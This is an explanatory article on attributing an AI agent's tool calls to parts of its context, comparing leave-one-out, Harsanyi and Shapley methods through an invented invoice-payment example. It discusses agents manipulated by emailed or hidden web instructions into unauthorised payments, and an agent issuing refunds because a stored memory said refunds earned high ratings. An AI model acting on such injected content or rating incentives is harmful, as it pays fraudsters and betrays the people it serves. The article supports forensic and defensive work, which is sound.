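# How reliable are interaction-based attributions of which context caused an agent's action

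## What it means to trace a tool call to its context

Context attribution is the task of finding which parts of a language model's input led it to a particular output. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) describes the task for written answers. A model reads some articles and writes a sentence, and the method scores each part of the articles by how much it contributed to that sentence. The same question now arises for actions. A model that can send email, change a booking or pay a bill will sometimes do the wrong thing, or do the right thing for bad reasons, and someone then has to find out which parts of its input caused it.

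Models that act in this way are called agents, which Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines as large language models that use tools in a loop. A tool is an operation such as a web search, a directory look-up or a bank transfer. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes an arrangement in which the model writes a structured request, other software carries it out, and the result goes back into the conversation. That request is the tool call, and it contains the tool's name and arguments, such as an amount and an account number.

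The context is all the text the model can read when it writes the call: standing instructions, tool descriptions, the user's request, earlier messages, retrieved documents, notes from memory and the results of earlier calls. Some of this text comes from people with authority over the agent, but some may come from strangers.

### What a log leaves open

A log of an agent's run shows which messages and records were in the context, in what order, and which tool call resulted, but it doesn't show which of those messages and records influenced the call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording agent runs, distinguishes links that software can record as they happen from links that someone has to infer. The log can show that one agent sent another a message, but to find out whether the outcome would have been different without it, an investigator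 has to run the agent again without the message or track the flow of information by some other means. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't reliably identify the cause either, because it can cite a passage that played no part in its decision and leave out a stored note that did.

*The Why Behind the Action* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that issues a refund when a customer asks about a late delivery. The log offers no obvious place to look for the cause, since no tool failed, no message reported an error, and the customer may well be pleased. The paper's analysis attributes the refund to a stored memory that earlier refunds had earned high ratings.

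*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) proposes that anyone who claims an agent acted because of something in its history should restore the agent to a saved point, change only that thing, and let the same agent continue. Existing methods often don't do this. AgentLocate, for example, defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose correction would have changed the outcome, but it has a model estimate which step that is by reading the log, without running the correction.

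### An invoice paid into a new account

Take an agent that handles a company's bills. A member of staff asks it to pay a supplier's invoice, and it calls the payment tool with an account number that the company has never used. Three things in its context bear on the account:

- E, an email that gives the new account number
- P, a note saying that account changes sent by email are valid
- D, a directory record with the supplier's old account number

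This is a familiar setting for fraud. Criminals posing as suppliers or colleagues in emails took $3 billion in 2025, according to IC3, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The FBI's advice page on *business email compromise*, the usual name for this crime, tells people to verify any change of account number with the person who requests it. Note P tells the agent that it can skip this check. Related tricks have already worked on agents. The OECD's July 2026 incident entry, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, describes two campaigns in which instructions hidden in web pages led agents to make unauthorised payments.

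E, P and D are the *sources*, the units of context that an investigator can remove. The *target* is the part of the action that needs explaining, here the payment into the new account. The choice of target matters because a source may bear on only one part of an action. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (Liao, Huang et al., 2026) examines the tool and each argument separately, because a stale address matters a great deal to whom an email should go, but not to whether to send it. Similarly, D counts against paying into the new account, not against paying the invoice at all.

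The *score*, written v(S), measures how strongly the model supports the target when only the sources in the set S are present. In this example, it is the probability of the call. *Ablation* means removing or replacing one or more sources and measuring the score again. The standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the request to pay always stay in place, so "none" in the table below means the agent has these but no information about accounts. The figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.

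| Sources present | Probability of the call |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| E | 0.20 |
| P | 0 |
| D | 0 |
| E and P | 0.90 |
| E and D | 0.10 |
| P and D | 0 |
| E, P and D | 0.80 |

Every row without E has a score of 0, since the new account number appears nowhere else. The last row is the real run. From these eight numbers an investigator can calculate three different sets of credit:

| | E | P | D | E with P | E with D | Sum |
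|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out effect | 0.80 | 0.70 | −0.10 | – | – | 1.40 |
| Harsanyi interaction | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0.80 |
| Shapley value | 0.50 | 0.35 | −0.05 | – | – | 0.80 |

**Leave-one-out effects** are the changes in score when one source at a time is deleted from the full context, and they show what would have stopped this payment. Deleting the email (E) lowers the score from 0.80 to 0, so it would have stopped the payment. Deleting the note (P) lowers the score to 0.10, which would have made the payment unlikely. Deleting the directory record (D) raises it to 0.90, so the record slightly discouraged the payment.

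These effects can't be read as shares of the total, though, because they sum to 1.40, while the three sources together raised the score by only 0.80. Deleting either the email or the note removes what the two contribute only in combination, so that contribution is counted in both figures. Deleting both lowers the score by 0.80, not the 1.50 we would expect from adding their separate effects. The mismatch is a sign of *interaction*, the difference between a joint effect and the sum of the separate effects.

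Sources do not always interact. Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate their method with an answer about the weather in Antarctica that depends mainly on two sources. Removing both has about the same effect as the two separate removals added together, so a list of single-source effects is enough for this answer, but not for the invoice.

Looking only at the full context can also hide a source's influence. Liao and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, a baggage task in which the user currently authorised two bags but an old stored preference was for four. The model answered two with the full context, four when they removed the current authorisation, and two again when they also removed the old preference. This is a single case, but it shows why one would want to score many subsets of the context, including some far from the agent's actual prompt.

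**Harsanyi interactions** start at the other end, from the empty set, and build up. A single source gets whatever it adds on its own, which is 0.20 for E and nothing for P or D. A pair gets its joint score minus what its members have already received: 0.90 − 0.20 − 0 = 0.70 for E with P, and 0.10 − 0.20 − 0 = −0.10 for E with D. For all three together the remainder is 0.80 − (0.20 + 0.70 − 0.10) = 0. In general,

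I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T), summed over every subset T of S,

where |S| is the number of sources in S. Here the investigator sees how the sources worked. The email alone would now and then have been enough. Most of the pull came from the email and the note in combination, and the directory record did nothing except hold the email back. The 0 for P on its own does not clear the note. It means that a rule about emailed changes has no effect on the payment until there is an emailed change for it to apply to.

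The interactions sum to the full score minus the empty one, which is 0.80. They also explain why the leave-one-out effects sum to more, 1.40. The leave-one-out effect of a source is the sum of all the interactions that contain it, so adding up these effects counts each pair twice. The two pairs sum to 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60, which is the difference between 1.40 and 0.80.

**Shapley values** give each source one number, and these numbers add up to the total change in the score. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in game theory in 1951 as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. A source's value is the amount it changes the score when it is added, averaged over every possible order of adding the sources. With three sources, there are six orders. E adds 0.20 in the two orders where it comes first, 0.90 when it follows only P, 0.10 when it follows only D, and 0.80 in the two orders where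 it comes last, for an average of 0.50. Splitting each Harsanyi interaction equally among its members gives the same values. E gets its own 0.20, half of its 0.70 interaction with P, and half of its −0.10 interaction with D.

An investigator gets a division of the 0.80 into shares, which are harder to picture than the effect of a deletion. The note (P) has a share of 0.35, but no single removal of it lowers the score by that amount. Depending on which other pieces are present, the note adds as much as 0.70 or nothing, and 0.35 is the average over situations most of which never occurred. A single order can give very different credit. Qian and colleagues use the order in which the run unfolded, revealing the history piece by piece and recording how the log-probability of the action changes. Applied to the probabilities in the invoice table, that procedure would give the note 0.70 if it arrived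 last, after the record and the email. If the email arrived last, it would get the whole 0.80.

### Influence, permission and responsibility

All of these numbers measure influence. Deleting context and rescoring can't show whether the email was *permitted* to determine the account number, because that depends on the company's rules. Liao and colleagues therefore get the rule from whoever runs the application and apply it to each source and each target. Suppose the company accepts new account numbers only through its directory. Then the email had a large influence without permission, while the directory record had hardly any influence even though it was permitted. A different rule could reverse this verdict without changing the scores.

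Deciding what a rule permits takes judgement, and people differ. In the same study, three outside annotators relabelled 300 targets. They agreed 85.4% of the time on whether a source was an unauthorised competitor, and their settled labels, in four categories, matched the original ones in 78.9% of cases. An audit that combines attribution with permission is also subject to this disagreement.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish the sources that cause a statement from those that support it. When a model misreads a passage, the passage causes the statement but does not support it. Wang and colleagues similarly note that a false memory can cause an agent's action without being a good reason for it.

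*Responsibility* needs more facts than either influence or permission. Even the narrow claim that one step of a run is responsible for the outcome is an inference, as Wang and colleagues stress, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Judging people's responsibility also requires knowing who wrote the note, whether they had the authority to, and whether someone decided that the agent could pay a new account without a telephone call. The note's Shapley value is about 44% of the total, but that doesn't make its author 44% to blame, since they may have meant it for one trusted supplier and never expected an agent to apply it to every supplier.

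### Where errors enter

An attribution can go wrong in the removal of sources, the choice of index, the sampling, or the use of the result.

In the table, removing D only means that the agent doesn't know the old account. In a real prompt, it may also leave a directory look-up with no answer. The model may rarely have seen such a prompt, in which case part of the 0.90 in that row would be a reaction to the missing answer. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, avoids removal for this reason and instead resamples the agent's choice at a given step. Removing a whole tool is riskier still. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026) points out that the usual methods assume the environment otherwise stays the same, even though the tool may be the agent's only access to part of it.

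The index can mislead even when it is calculated correctly. From the tables above, the note's influence can correctly be given as 0.70, as 0 alone and 0.70 jointly with the email, or as 0.35. An influence of 0.35 therefore means almost nothing to a reader who doesn't know which calculation produced it. Mahale found a similar dependence on method in a simulated chain of four steps. One rule selected the step at which the outcome became inevitable, and another selected the step whose own action made the difference. The two rules gave different steps in 52 of 60 runs.

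Sampling error can arise because only some subsets of the sources are scored, or because the scores themselves are estimates. Three sources have eight subsets, and the eight sources in each of Liao and colleagues' tasks have 256, so a computer can score them all. The Antarctica example has 98 sources and about 3 × 10²⁹ subsets, of which Cohen-Wang and colleagues scored 32 and fitted a simple model to the results. If a provider does not give out probabilities, an investigator has to estimate each score by running the agent repeatedly and counting how often it takes the action. With 20 runs for each row, the −0.10 effect of the directory record would have a standard error of about 0.11, so the investigator could not tell whether the record made the payment less likely.

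Even a sound number can lead to a bad decision. Suppose the company reads that the note contributed 0.70, deletes it, and ends the investigation. The row for E and D shows that, given the same email, the agent would still pay into the new account one time in ten.

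## Fixing the sources, the target and the score

The invoice example came with three sources, one target and one score. In a real case, an investigator has to choose these before removing anything, and different choices give different credit for the same payment. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores have no fixed meaning until someone specifies the score, what stays fixed, the output to be explained, the process that generates it, and the parts of the input that can receive credit.

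### Cutting the context into sources

A source can be a message, a record, a sentence or a single word. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences but leave the choice to the application. Liao and colleagues use whole pieces of evidence, such as a look-up result or a stored note, and leave the system instructions, tool descriptions and output format unchanged.

Context that stays the same in every run can't receive credit, however much it matters. Suppose the company's standing instructions tell the agent to settle invoices without asking questions. This instruction may be why the email and the note work so well together, but it is present in every row of the table, so the email and the note get all the credit. An investigator who suspects the instructions has to include them among the sources being varied.

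How the context is divided into sources also determines which interactions can appear. The table below uses the invoice figures and divides the context in three ways: as before, with the email (E) and the note (P) merged into one source (M), and with the email split into two sentences. In the third division, E1 announces a new account, E2 gives the account number, and the email has no effect unless both sentences are present.

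| Cut | Harsanyi interactions | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| E, P, D | E 0.20; E with P 0.70; E with D −0.10 | E 0.50; P 0.35; D −0.05 |
| M, D | M 0.90; M with D −0.10 | M 0.85; D −0.05 |
| E1, E2, P, D | E1 with E2 0.20; E1, E2 and P 0.70; E1, E2 and D −0.10 | E1 0.30; E2 0.30; P 0.23; D −0.03 |

After the merger, the 0.70 that the email and the note produced together becomes part of M's own effect. A reader would conclude that a single document was enough, and would not learn that a rule in the company's notes had turned an occasional mistake into a likely one. The merger also makes the question of permission harder to answer, because the email and the note have different authors.

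Splitting the email lowers the note's Shapley value from 0.35 to 0.23, although the note and its effect on the agent are unchanged, because the note now shares the 0.70 with two partners instead of one. The email's total rises from 0.50 to 0.60, so in this case a document gains credit just by being split into more pieces. The note's leave-one-out effect stays at 0.70, since deleting the note from the full prompt is the same operation however the email is split.

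In some tasks, how the context is divided seems to matter less. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model answer questions from several Wikipedia paragraphs. They found a correlation of 0.97 between the effect of deleting a whole paragraph and the sum of the effects of deleting its sentences one at a time. In the invoice example, however, the separate effects of the email and the note sum to almost twice their joint effect. A correlation over many paragraphs can stay high even when a few of them behave like the invoice.

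Liao and colleagues merged pieces of evidence with the same origin or type in agent tasks, and still found unauthorised sources in strong interactions more often than chance would predict. However, the mergers only reduced eight sources to about seven, and an average over thousands of targets can be stable even if the explanation of any one call is not.

Splitting a source requires new runs, but merging doesn't, because the scores for M and D are already among the eight rows of the original table. So it makes sense to start by dividing the context as finely as the budget allows, keep text by different authors separate, and merge later if the detail turns out not to matter.

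### Choosing which part of the call to explain

A tool call contains several decisions, which can rest on different sources. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that cancels a booking. The airline's policy and the customer's confirmation explain the choice of tool, while the booking number comes from the customer's original request.

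The score in the invoice example covers the whole call, so it mixes the decision to pay with the choice of account. Here are the four rows that contain the email, with the probability split into those two parts. The split is also invented, but the parts multiply to the earlier figures.

| Sources present | Agent makes a payment | New account, given a payment | Whole call |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
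| E and P | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| E and D | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| E, P and D | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Without the directory record (D), the agent knows of only one account, so it either pays into that one or stops to ask. With the record, it always pays, but which account it pays into is uncertain.

The record makes a payment more likely (from 0.90 to 1.00) and the new account less likely (from 1.00 to 0.80). These effects partly cancel, so the record's leave-one-out effect on the whole call is only −0.10. The note raises the whole-call score by 0.70 with or without the record. Without the record, it leads the agent to pay instead of asking; with the record, it leads the agent to choose the new account over the old one. A company that wants to prevent a repeat would need to know which of these happened.

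In logarithms the parts add up exactly:

log P(call) = log P(tool) + log P(arguments | tool)

Every effect and interaction in log-probability therefore splits into a part for the tool and a part for the arguments. When Liao and colleagues score an argument, their question to the model already names the tool, so the score reflects support for the argument's value alone. Results differed between tools and arguments. For Qwen3-4B, on tasks the researchers wrote, interactions involving unauthorised sources made up 41% of interaction strength for arguments and 27% for tools. On tasks adapted from a retail and airline benchmark, they made up 29% for arguments and 41% for tools.

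The investigator also has to decide how to treat text the model wrote just before the target. Suppose the agent first writes "the supplier has moved to the account ending 4471" and then makes the call. If that sentence stays in the prompt, deleting the email will hardly lower the score, because the model can still copy the number from the sentence. The email would seem to have had little effect, although the agent got the number from it.

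Nguyen describes a related mistake, the self-attribution fallacy, which is to conclude that the prompt didn't matter because credit went to the model's own earlier words. In a test on 120 questions, the model's own words received 29% of the credit for the next word and the question received 25%. Those figures reflect what helped the model predict its next word, but they don't show where the content came from. To trace the account number, an investigator can delete the email and either delete the agent's preliminary sentence too or let the agent write a new one.

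### Four kinds of score

Suppose the recorded call consists of m tokens, the short pieces of text that a model writes one at a time. Let q_t(S) be the probability that the model gives to token t when it has the sources in S and the earlier tokens of the call, and let p(S) be the product of these probabilities, which is the probability of the whole call. The main candidates for v(S) are then:

- log-probability: log p(S) = Σ log q_t(S)
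- log-odds: log [p(S) / (1 − p(S))]
- frequency: k(S) / n, where the agent makes the call in k of n fresh runs
- similarity: cos(R_S, R_full), which compares the agent's whole response with its response to the full context

**Log-probability and log-odds** both measure how strongly the model supports the call exactly as recorded. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use log-odds, which have no limits, because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1 and are therefore awkward to fit with a simple additive model. Some studies, such as *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. This makes long and short calls easier to compare but doesn't change the ranking of the sources for any one call.

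Liao and colleagues add up the log-odds of each token, which gives a lot of weight to tokens that were already almost certain. If a token's probability rises from 0.999 to 0.9999, its log-odds rise by 2.3 and its log-probability by only 0.0009. This may partly explain why their results depend so much on the formula. They ranked 5,400 targets by the share of interaction strength that involved unauthorised sources, once with log-odds and once with log-probability. The rank correlation between the two lists was only 0.63, and the top fifths shared little more than a third of their targets.

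**Frequency** measures something slightly different, because the agent writes everything afresh, including any reasoning before the call. Counting also requires a rule for which calls are the same, since "500" and "500.00" are the same payment. *AttriGuard* (2026) describes a defence against hidden instructions that reduces frequency to a yes or no. It runs the agent once more on weakened versions of the tool results and checks whether roughly the same call reappears. One run takes little enough compute for a live check, but it can't distinguish a call that happens nine times in ten from one that always happens. Counts are also hard to convert to log-odds, which are infinite when the call appears in all of the runs or none of them.

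*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) uses **similarity** as the score and treats the agent's tools, instead of its records, as the sources. The method runs the agent with different sets of tools and turns each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares each list with the one from the run with all the tools, then uses the similarity scores to calculate a Shapley value for each tool. With eight tools, it scores about 130 of the 256 possible sets, always including those that leave out exactly one tool.

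Horovicz tested this on GPT-4o-mini with tools such as a calculator and a stock-price look-up. On nine prompts with three tools, the tool expected to matter always ranked first. With four irrelevant tools added, it ranked first in six prompts out of seven. Removing the top-ranked tool lowered the similarity by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the bottom-ranked one. This last result is not very surprising, because the method calculates the ranking from the same similarity after the same removals.

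These were easy cases, in which losing the right tool changes the whole answer. For the invoice, a similarity score could miss the difference that matters, because "Paid into the account ending 4471" and "Paid into the account ending 9023" are almost the same sentence, but one of them describes a fraud. Deleting a source from the full context also can never raise the score, because the full response already has the maximum similarity of 1 with itself. So the directory record, which held the payment back, could not show a negative leave-one-out effect. Horovicz also acknowledges that the method does not measure interactions between tools.

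### Interactions that come from the scale

Suppose two sources, A and B, each add 2 to the log-odds of a call, whether or not the other is present. They don't interact in log-odds. The table shows the resulting probabilities for three starting points.

| Log-odds with neither | Probability with neither | With A or B alone | With both | Interaction in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.50 | +0.28 |
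| −2 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | −0.28 |

The last column is the probability with both sources, minus the probabilities with each source alone, plus the probability with neither. A and B do exactly the same thing in every row, but they seem to reinforce each other in the top row and interfere with each other in the bottom row. This is because probabilities can change more in the middle of their range than near 0 or 1. With log-probability, the interaction in the top row is −0.46, so the same four scores can yield a positive interaction, none, or a negative one.

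The invoice example is similar. Given the email, the directory record lowers the probability of the call by 0.10 both without the note (from 0.20 to 0.10) and with it (from 0.90 to 0.80). The record and the note therefore do not interact in probability, but they interact by 0.58 in log-probability, because the record halves the probability without the note and reduces it by only a ninth with it.

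The zeros in the invoice table cause more trouble. A real model gives almost any call some tiny probability, and logarithms magnify the differences between tiny probabilities. Suppose the payment has a probability of one in a million without the email or the note. If adding the note alone doesn't change that, the email and the note have an interaction of 3.6 in log-odds. If the note alone raises it to 36 in a million, a change nobody watching the agent would notice, the interaction disappears.

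Some interactions don't depend on the scale. If a source raises the score in one context and lowers it in another, no rescaling that keeps the scores in order can make the two effects equal. Other interactions can depend on the scale, so they are worth calculating in both probability and log-odds. Probability is better for measuring how often the agent would make the payment. Log-odds are better for comparing the strength of evidence when the call is already nearly certain. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' example, the effects of the two Antarctica sources added up in log-odds.

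A large change in score may also leave the action unchanged. An agent that always takes its most likely option will take the same action whether that option's probability is 0.999 or 0.60, even though the log-odds fall from 6.9 to 0.4. When two options are almost equally likely, a tiny change in score can switch the action.

Liao and colleagues tested whether larger score changes go with changed actions in two models. For each model, they took the 60 examples with the most leave-one-out credit on unauthorised sources and the 60 with the least, and removed those sources. In a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the scores moved by 8.3 log-odds more in the high group than in the low group, but the argument was no more likely to change. In Qwen3-30B, the scores moved by 5.4 log-odds more in the high group, and the argument changed more often, by 11.7 percentage points. The size of a score change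 is therefore a poor guide to whether the agent would have acted differently without a source. To claim that it would have, an investigator should rerun the agent with the source removed.

### When the model gives no probabilities

Many of the agents that people most want to investigate run on closed models. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael et al., 2026) reports that the Claude and GPT-5 families give users no log-probabilities, and that other closed models at best give them for a few of the most likely tokens. An investigator can still count calls over fresh runs, but scoring many subsets this way is expensive.

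If a provider gives a few log-probabilities, one can ask the model whether the context supports the recorded call and use log P(yes) − log P(no) as the score. Liao and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, on examples that open models had already sorted into high and low reliance on unauthorised sources. Removing those sources moved GPT-4o-mini's score by 3.69 in the high group and 2.98 in the low group, but moved GPT-4o's score by about the same amount in both (1.41 and 1.45). The yes-or-no score also measures something rather different from direct scoring. In two open models where they could compare the two, the rank correlations over 60 targets were only 0.65 and 0.59.

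Another solution is to use a *proxy*, which is a smaller, open model that reads the same context and scores the closed model's call. *CausalArmor* (2026) describes a defence that uses the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 in this way. The proxy only has to supply probabilities for the call, not make the call itself.

The most encouraging evidence comes from Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, who compared the leave-one-out effects of sentences in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with those in smaller Llama models. The correlation was 0.94 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.88 for one with 1 billion. But all these models come from the same developer, and an investigator of a closed model often has no smaller model from its developer to work with.

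Chlenski and colleagues tested the harder case. They gave eleven models from four families 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a short passage, and deleted one sentence of the passage at a time. They report r², the square of the correlation, which would be 0.88 and 0.77 for the Llama results above. The median r² between open and closed models was 0.40. Chance variation can't explain a figure this low, since repeated measurements agreed at 0.91 or better. When they deleted single words instead of sentences, the median over all pairs of models fell from 0.45 to 0.17, so a proxy is less trustworthy for single words than for whole sentences.

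It is also not enough for the proxy to give the same answers as the agent. Agreement on answers had a median r² of 0.72, compared with 0.45 for agreement on the effects of sentences. Part of this gap comes from the mix of questions, because models that mostly answer correctly will agree on which answers are "yes" and which are "no". Among questions with the same correct answer, the gap nearly closed, but only because agreement on answers fell, while agreement on the effects of sentences stayed at about 0.43. Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues similarly found that proxies more likely to take the agent's action were not consistently better at finding that action's sources.

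A proxy does better when one piece of text dominates. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to explain GPT-4o and selected the one-third of prompts in which a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer. On these, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 63% for counting shared words and 29% for guessing. On the other prompts, it did so 47% of the time. Qwen's confidence in its answer did not help predict when it would identify the right sentence.

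Attributions averaged over many cases may transfer between models better than explanations of single cases. Zhang and colleagues ranked tools by how much their outputs supported a model's answers, on average, across many requests of the same type, and found that other models could often reuse the tools selected this way. This helps a developer decide which tools to offer, but an investigator has only one payment to explain.

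The studies by Liu, Kandpal and Raffel and by Chlenski and colleagues measured the effects of deleting text from the full context in question answering. They didn't test whether interactions carry over, or whether anything carries over for tool calls. An interaction is a difference between several scores, so it can be wrong even when each score is roughly right.

Strictly, an attribution computed on a proxy explains only how the proxy responds to the context. Given the invoice prompt, the proxy might assign the fraudulent payment a very low probability, and the attribution could still show that the note raised that probability. That the note influenced the real agent is then a hypothesis, though often one that is easy to test. If deleting the note lowers the agent's probability of making the payment from 0.80 to 0.10, twenty runs with the note and twenty without it will almost certainly show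 the difference.

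## Removing sources without distorting the prompt

Deleting the note from the invoice prompt removes the rule that account changes sent by email are valid. It also leaves an artificial prompt, which may still mention "the policy below" after the policy is gone. If the agent then stops paying, the reason could be the missing rule or the strange prompt. The change in score includes both effects, but an investigator wants only the effect of the missing rule.

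A prompt is *out-of-distribution* if it is unlike those the model receives in use. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) studies the systematic error that such inputs cause, called *missingness bias*. In its clearest example, an image model correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan, but answers "healthy" when parts of the scan that don't contain the tumour are blacked out. An attribution based on this removal would wrongly treat those parts as evidence of the tumour.

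To measure the bias, they compare how often the model gives each answer on intact inputs and on inputs with random parts removed:

bias = Σ p_removed(c) · log [p_removed(c) / p_intact(c)], summed over the possible answers c.

The result is zero if the mix of answers stays the same. For the invoice agent, the answers could be paying the new account, paying the old one, or asking a question. But an agent that knows less *should* ask more questions, so part of any shift would be reasonable behaviour. A high figure is therefore a warning, but it doesn't measure how large the error is.

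### How an agent's prompt breaks

The parts of an agent's prompt refer to each other, so removing one can leave another referring to missing text. If the user writes "follow the note on account changes" and the note has been removed, the agent may search for it, ask about it or guess what it contained.

Tool calls and their results depend on each other even more closely. Suppose that deleting the directory record but keeping the look-up that fetched it makes the agent more cautious, lowering the probability of the payment by 0.10 whenever the email is present and the record is missing. Without this reaction, the email alone would score 0.30 instead of 0.20, and the email and the note together 1.00 instead of 0.90. The record's effect would then be −0.20 instead of −0.10, so the ablation hides half of the record's restraining effect. Deleting the look-up together with the record avoids this.

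Removing a source also shortens the prompt and moves the later text forward, and a model may respond to either change. Liao and colleagues tested the effect of position by shuffling the sources. The share of interaction strength that involved unauthorised sources changed by at most 1.1 percentage points for any model and dataset. These figures are averages, so order could still matter for a single payment.

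Finally, removing sources may leave the agent too little to act on, so it asks for clarification. The invoice agent does this four times in five when it has only the email. Scoring the choice of account separately from the decision to pay keeps these requests from affecting the result. But Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining context may not determine any answer, in which case the score partly reflects a forced guess.

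### A false interaction

A small artefact can make two sources appear to interact when they don't. Suppose the probability of a call would be 0.2 without sources A and B, and each source adds 0.3 whether or not the other is present. But removing both leaves the prompt so bare that the agent sometimes asks a question instead, which lowers the measured probability from 0.2 to 0.1.

| Sources present | Score without the artefact | Measured score |
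|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Without the artefact, the interaction is 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0. With the measured scores, it is 0.8 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.1. The whole −0.1 comes from the agent's reaction to the bare prompt, but a reader would take it to mean that A and B partly duplicate each other.

The artefact also raises the Harsanyi effect of each single source from 0.3 to 0.4 and each Shapley value from 0.3 to 0.35. The leave-one-out effects stay at 0.3 because they never use the empty prompt.

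The score of the empty prompt enters every Harsanyi interaction, so an error in that score affects more interactions as the number of sources grows. The sign of the error depends on the number of sources in the set. If there are eight sources and the empty prompt scores 0.1 too low, all 255 interactions are wrong by 0.1, too high for sets with an odd number of sources and too low for sets with an even number. Each Shapley value is wrong by only 0.1/8, or about 0.01.

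Some artefacts distort single-source effects but leave the interactions correct. For example, if each missing source artificially lowers the score by 0.1 regardless of what else is missing, every single-source effect is 0.1 too high. An investigator who looks only for suspicious interactions would miss this error.

### What each kind of removal compares

An investigator can remove the note in several ways, and each compares the real run with a different alternative.

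| Operator | What replaces the note | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Nothing | What would the agent do without this text? |
| Placeholder | "Note unavailable" | What would it do if it knew of a note but could not read it? |
| Neutral replacement | A note about filing invoices by month | Does the content of the note matter, or only the presence of a note? |
| Matched replacement | A note saying that changes of *postal address* sent by email are valid | Does the permission to change accounts matter, with the style, length and author unchanged? |
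| Resampling | A different note from the company's files in each run | What would the agent do with a typical note? |
| Change of origin | The same words, labelled as coming from an outsider | Does the stated author affect the agent's choice? |

Deletion suits a company deciding whether to keep the note. A matched replacement is better for showing that the permission itself caused the payment, because it leaves the rest of the prompt almost unchanged. But it takes more work, and the new text must not introduce its own influence. If the replacement said that emailed account changes are forbidden, the result would combine the effect of removing the permission with the effect of adding a ban.

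Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, show how much credit depends on the comparison case, using an output that is the product of two inputs, both equal to 1. Each input gets half the credit if the comparison case sets both to 0, but the second gets all of it if only the second is set to 0. Both calculations are correct. Similarly, the note's share of the credit will shrink if its replacement still gives some permission to accept emailed changes.

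Replacing a source with a placeholder keeps the prompt's structure but lets the agent see that something is missing. Liao and colleagues compared this with deletion on 90 targets, using placeholders that named the source and type of each missing item. The average share of interaction strength involving unauthorised sources was nearly the same, at 35.8% with deletion and 35.3% with placeholders. But the share for individual targets differed by 7.4 percentage points on average, and the rank correlation between the two methods was 0.757.

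**Resampling** did worst of five removal methods in an older experiment, even though every replacement is a realistic text. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, removed random words from the inputs of two text classifiers, BERT and RoBERTa, and took a greater loss of accuracy as a sign that the inputs were less like the model's training data. Replacing words with BERT's special mask symbol, or blocking the model's attention to them, reduced accuracy least. Deleting the words reduced it by up to 4.7 points more. Resampling, done by averaging over plausible substitutes, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method.

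Some of these losses may come from changes in meaning rather than from strange text. A plausible substitute for "dreadful" in a film review might be "wonderful", which reads naturally but changes the right answer. BERT was also trained with its mask symbol, whereas an agent may never have seen a placeholder like the one in the table. The ranking therefore may not hold for agents, though the experiment shows that the choice of operator can change a model's answers considerably.

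An investigator can also resample an agent's own earlier steps, as Mahale does, but the measured effect is zero whenever the agent would choose the same action every time.

**Changing a source's stated origin** leaves its content in place, so it can't measure what the content contributed. It can test whether the agent distinguishes a company rule from a stranger's claim, which models do only partly.

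### The dispute over unrealistic inputs

Researchers disagree about whether unrealistic inputs invalidate an attribution. Hase and colleagues credit Sara Hooker and colleagues with the most concrete form of the objection, which is that when a model does worse on an altered input, it is hard to tell whether the missing information or the unfamiliar input caused the drop. Hooker and colleagues propose removing the same information from the training data, retraining the model and measuring how well it does.

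Hase and colleagues reply that, for a given trained model, there is no doubt that its answer changed because someone changed the input. Asking what it would have done if it had been trained on such inputs is asking about a different model. This reply seems right for the invoice, because the company wants to know why *this* agent paid, and a retrained agent might behave differently even on the original prompt.

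They still object to unrealistic inputs, because a model's response to them depends partly on accidents of training, such as its random starting weights. For example, suppose a classifier learns to label single words as positive or negative, and an explanation replaces the word with a mask symbol. The classifier never saw that symbol while learning the task, so every explanation relies on a response it had no data to learn, even though readers expect the explanation to reflect what the model learned.

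Their own remedy is to add training examples with most of the words removed. This raised accuracy on altered inputs by up to 22.9 points and almost eliminated the differences between operators, but lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by an average of 0.7 points. Someone investigating a payment can't retrain the agent that made it, but a developer who expects audits could include prompts with missing sources in the training from the start.

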